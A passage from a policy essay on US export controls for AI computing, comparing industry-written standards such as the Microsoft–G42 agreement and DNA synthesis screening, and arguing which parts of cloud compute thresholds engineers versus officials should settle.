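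G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, accepted a more elaborate private arrangement. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, the two signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, after talks with the American and Emirati governments. The agreement committed G42 to standards on security, trade compliance and responsible use of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London.

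That solves a problem BIS has with foreign operators, because a contract can cover conduct that American law may not. But the companies kept most of the terms private, so other operators could not copy them and outsiders could not tell how strict they were. G42 later developed a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A private framework can therefore help a company get a licence, which gives other companies a reason to write their own. It would be better for BIS to publish the conditions it found convincing.

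### What DNA synthesis companies did

Companies that make DNA to order faced a similar problem earlier. A customer sends a genetic sequence online, and the company makes the DNA and posts it to them. In 2006 a journalist at the Guardian ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA and received it at a home address in London.

In 2009 five large producers of synthetic genes formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a screening protocol. Members compare each ordered gene with a database of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and keep records for years. If a gene matches, an expert reviews the order, and the company may ask for an explanation or refuse the order. The US government published draft guidance that year and final guidance in 2010, but compliance was voluntary. The government did not decide until 2024 to require federally funded researchers to buy from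 companies that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

In 2009 two producers proposed a cheaper method that would have relied on software and a fixed list, without routine expert review. Other companies objected that this would lower the standard, and the consortium's protocol included expert review.

Several conditions made the agreement possible:

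- A company has to read the sequence in order to make it, so screening requires no extra access to the customer's work.
- Governments had already published lists of dangerous pathogens.
- The consortium's members had about 80% of the world's capacity.
- Suspicious orders were worth very little money, while one disaster could have ruined the whole industry.

Cloud computing shares only some of these. A few companies dominate the global market, but the November rule also covers small operators, which are the most likely to depend on a single Chinese tenant. A provider of rented hardware normally cannot see what its customers run, and no government has published a list of dangerous computing jobs to check for. The biggest difference is the amount of money at stake. A DNA company that refuses a suspicious order loses perhaps a few hundred dollars, whereas Tencent's reported contracts with one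 Japanese provider were worth $1.2 billion. Cloud companies might agree on how to check a customer's ownership, but they are unlikely to agree to turn away their largest customers unless a law requires all of them to.

The DNA companies' record since then gives reason for both optimism and caution. In a study published in 2025, Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software would not recognise them. They told the software's developers, who improved their tools before the method became public. The improved tools caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to work. The experts involved already knew one another, and they dealt with the weakness faster than a regulator could have amended a rule.

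But in another test, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at MIT disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 companies. Thirty-six filled the order. Splitting a DNA order among several suppliers is much the same trick as splitting a computing cluster among data centres, and a voluntary standard has trouble preventing either.

### Who gains from writing the standard

The argument for involving industry is strongest where officials lack data. SIA (2025), the trade association for American chipmakers, called the AI Diffusion Rule "uninformed by accurate data, market realities, and industry expertise" and objected that the controls covered mainstream products and older chips regardless of how many a customer bought. The SIA's members had sales at stake, but anyone with shipping data could check that claim. The November rule raises a similar concern because, according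 to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted it.

Companies can also use a standard against competitors. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states adopt as law, voted on whether to permit plastic conduit, pipe that protects wiring. The largest producer of steel conduit and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that competition law applied to this conduct, but by then the plastic producers had lost years of sales.

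Capture in cloud computing would probably be less obvious. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have services with FedRAMP High approval, so it would cost them relatively little if BIS required that level everywhere. A new operator in Johor would have to rebuild its procedures and hire an assessor with experience of an American government programme. The standard might improve security, but it would also move business to the companies best placed to help write it. Lower requirements for small operators would reduce this effect but weaken protection where smuggling is most likely.

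Competition law limits what companies can agree on among themselves. Agreeing on a method of counting chips is fairly safe, but jointly refusing certain customers could look like a boycott, so it is better for a government to make that decision. Heim and colleagues expected oversight of computing providers to have little effect on competition because it would apply only to very large projects. But they wrote in 2024, when the proposed thresholds were much higher than 12 million TPP. They also noted that American and British competition authorities were already looking into the ties between AI developers and cloud companies.

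Reaching consensus is also slow. NIST published the first draft of FIPS 140-3 in 2007 and approved the final version twelve years later. The delay was tolerable for the encryption exemption because the old standard still worked. But a method for adding up rented chips might be obsolete after two new generations of hardware. The 2023 number formats came out faster, mainly because seven companies that wanted compatible products could agree without a vote by national delegations.

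Some of the people most affected are not represented. None of the five countries that the November rule singles out belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. China doesn't either, though its engineers take part in the ISO/IEC committees. Export law has sometimes limited participation too. After BIS restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technical details in standards meetings that Huawei attended, and some held back. BIS issued an exception in 2020 and widened it in 2022.

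Heim and colleagues argue that oversight will succeed only if other countries adopt it, because customers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. They suggest that industry-led standards with privacy protections could help foreign customers trust the system. This seems right for measurement methods, which a Malaysian operator can test for itself. Such standards would do much less to persuade Malaysia that the United States should decide which tenants its data centres may accept.

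### What engineers can settle

Engineers should answer a question if people who disagree about China policy could still agree on the answer after seeing the same measurements. Most parts of a threshold involve one such question and another that measurements can't answer.

| Part of the threshold | Engineers can settle | Officials must decide |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one cluster | How fast a connection two sites need in order to train together | Whether to combine sites that can only run models together |
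| Chip speed | How to count new number formats | How much TPP requires a licence |
| Utilisation | What share of peak speed customers usually achieve | Whether to assume the usual share or the highest possible one |
| Chip identity and location | How a chip proves what it is and roughly where | Whether owners must switch the function on, and who sees the results |
| Customer checks | Which records are reliable evidence of ownership | Which owners to restrict, and at what shareholding |
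| Data centre security | How long a skilled thief would need to copy a model | How much risk of theft is acceptable |
| Incident reports | A common form, and which logs to attach | Whether an honest report protects the company from a penalty |

The row on utilisation shows how easily a political choice can pass for a technical one. Engineers might find that large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of peak speed. If the standard has providers assume 40%, they will miss some customers who have crossed the threshold. If it has them assume 100%, they will catch every customer who has crossed it but report many customers at more than twice their real total. The measurements can't settle which mistake is worse, because that depends on how much harm a missed customer could do and how much harm a false report would cause.

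BIS could make this division explicit. It would first publish the harm its threshold is meant to prevent and the mistakes it will accept. NIST, which already works with most of the relevant groups, could then bring together chipmakers, small operators and auditors, including some from the five countries, to write the counting method. The best test of their draft would be worked cases, such as tenants spread across linked sites, two customers sharing the same chips at different hours, or a recommender system running beside a language model. The method isn't ready if two auditors working separately get different totals for the same case.

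Operators could start by submitting real allocation data during the comment period on the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts confidential business information from companies if they also file a public version, so an operator could do this without revealing its customers' names. BIS should cite a dated edition of the resulting method and set a date for reviewing it. The engineers could then change how operators count, but a change that brought many more customers under the licence requirement would still need a decision by officials who answer to Congress.
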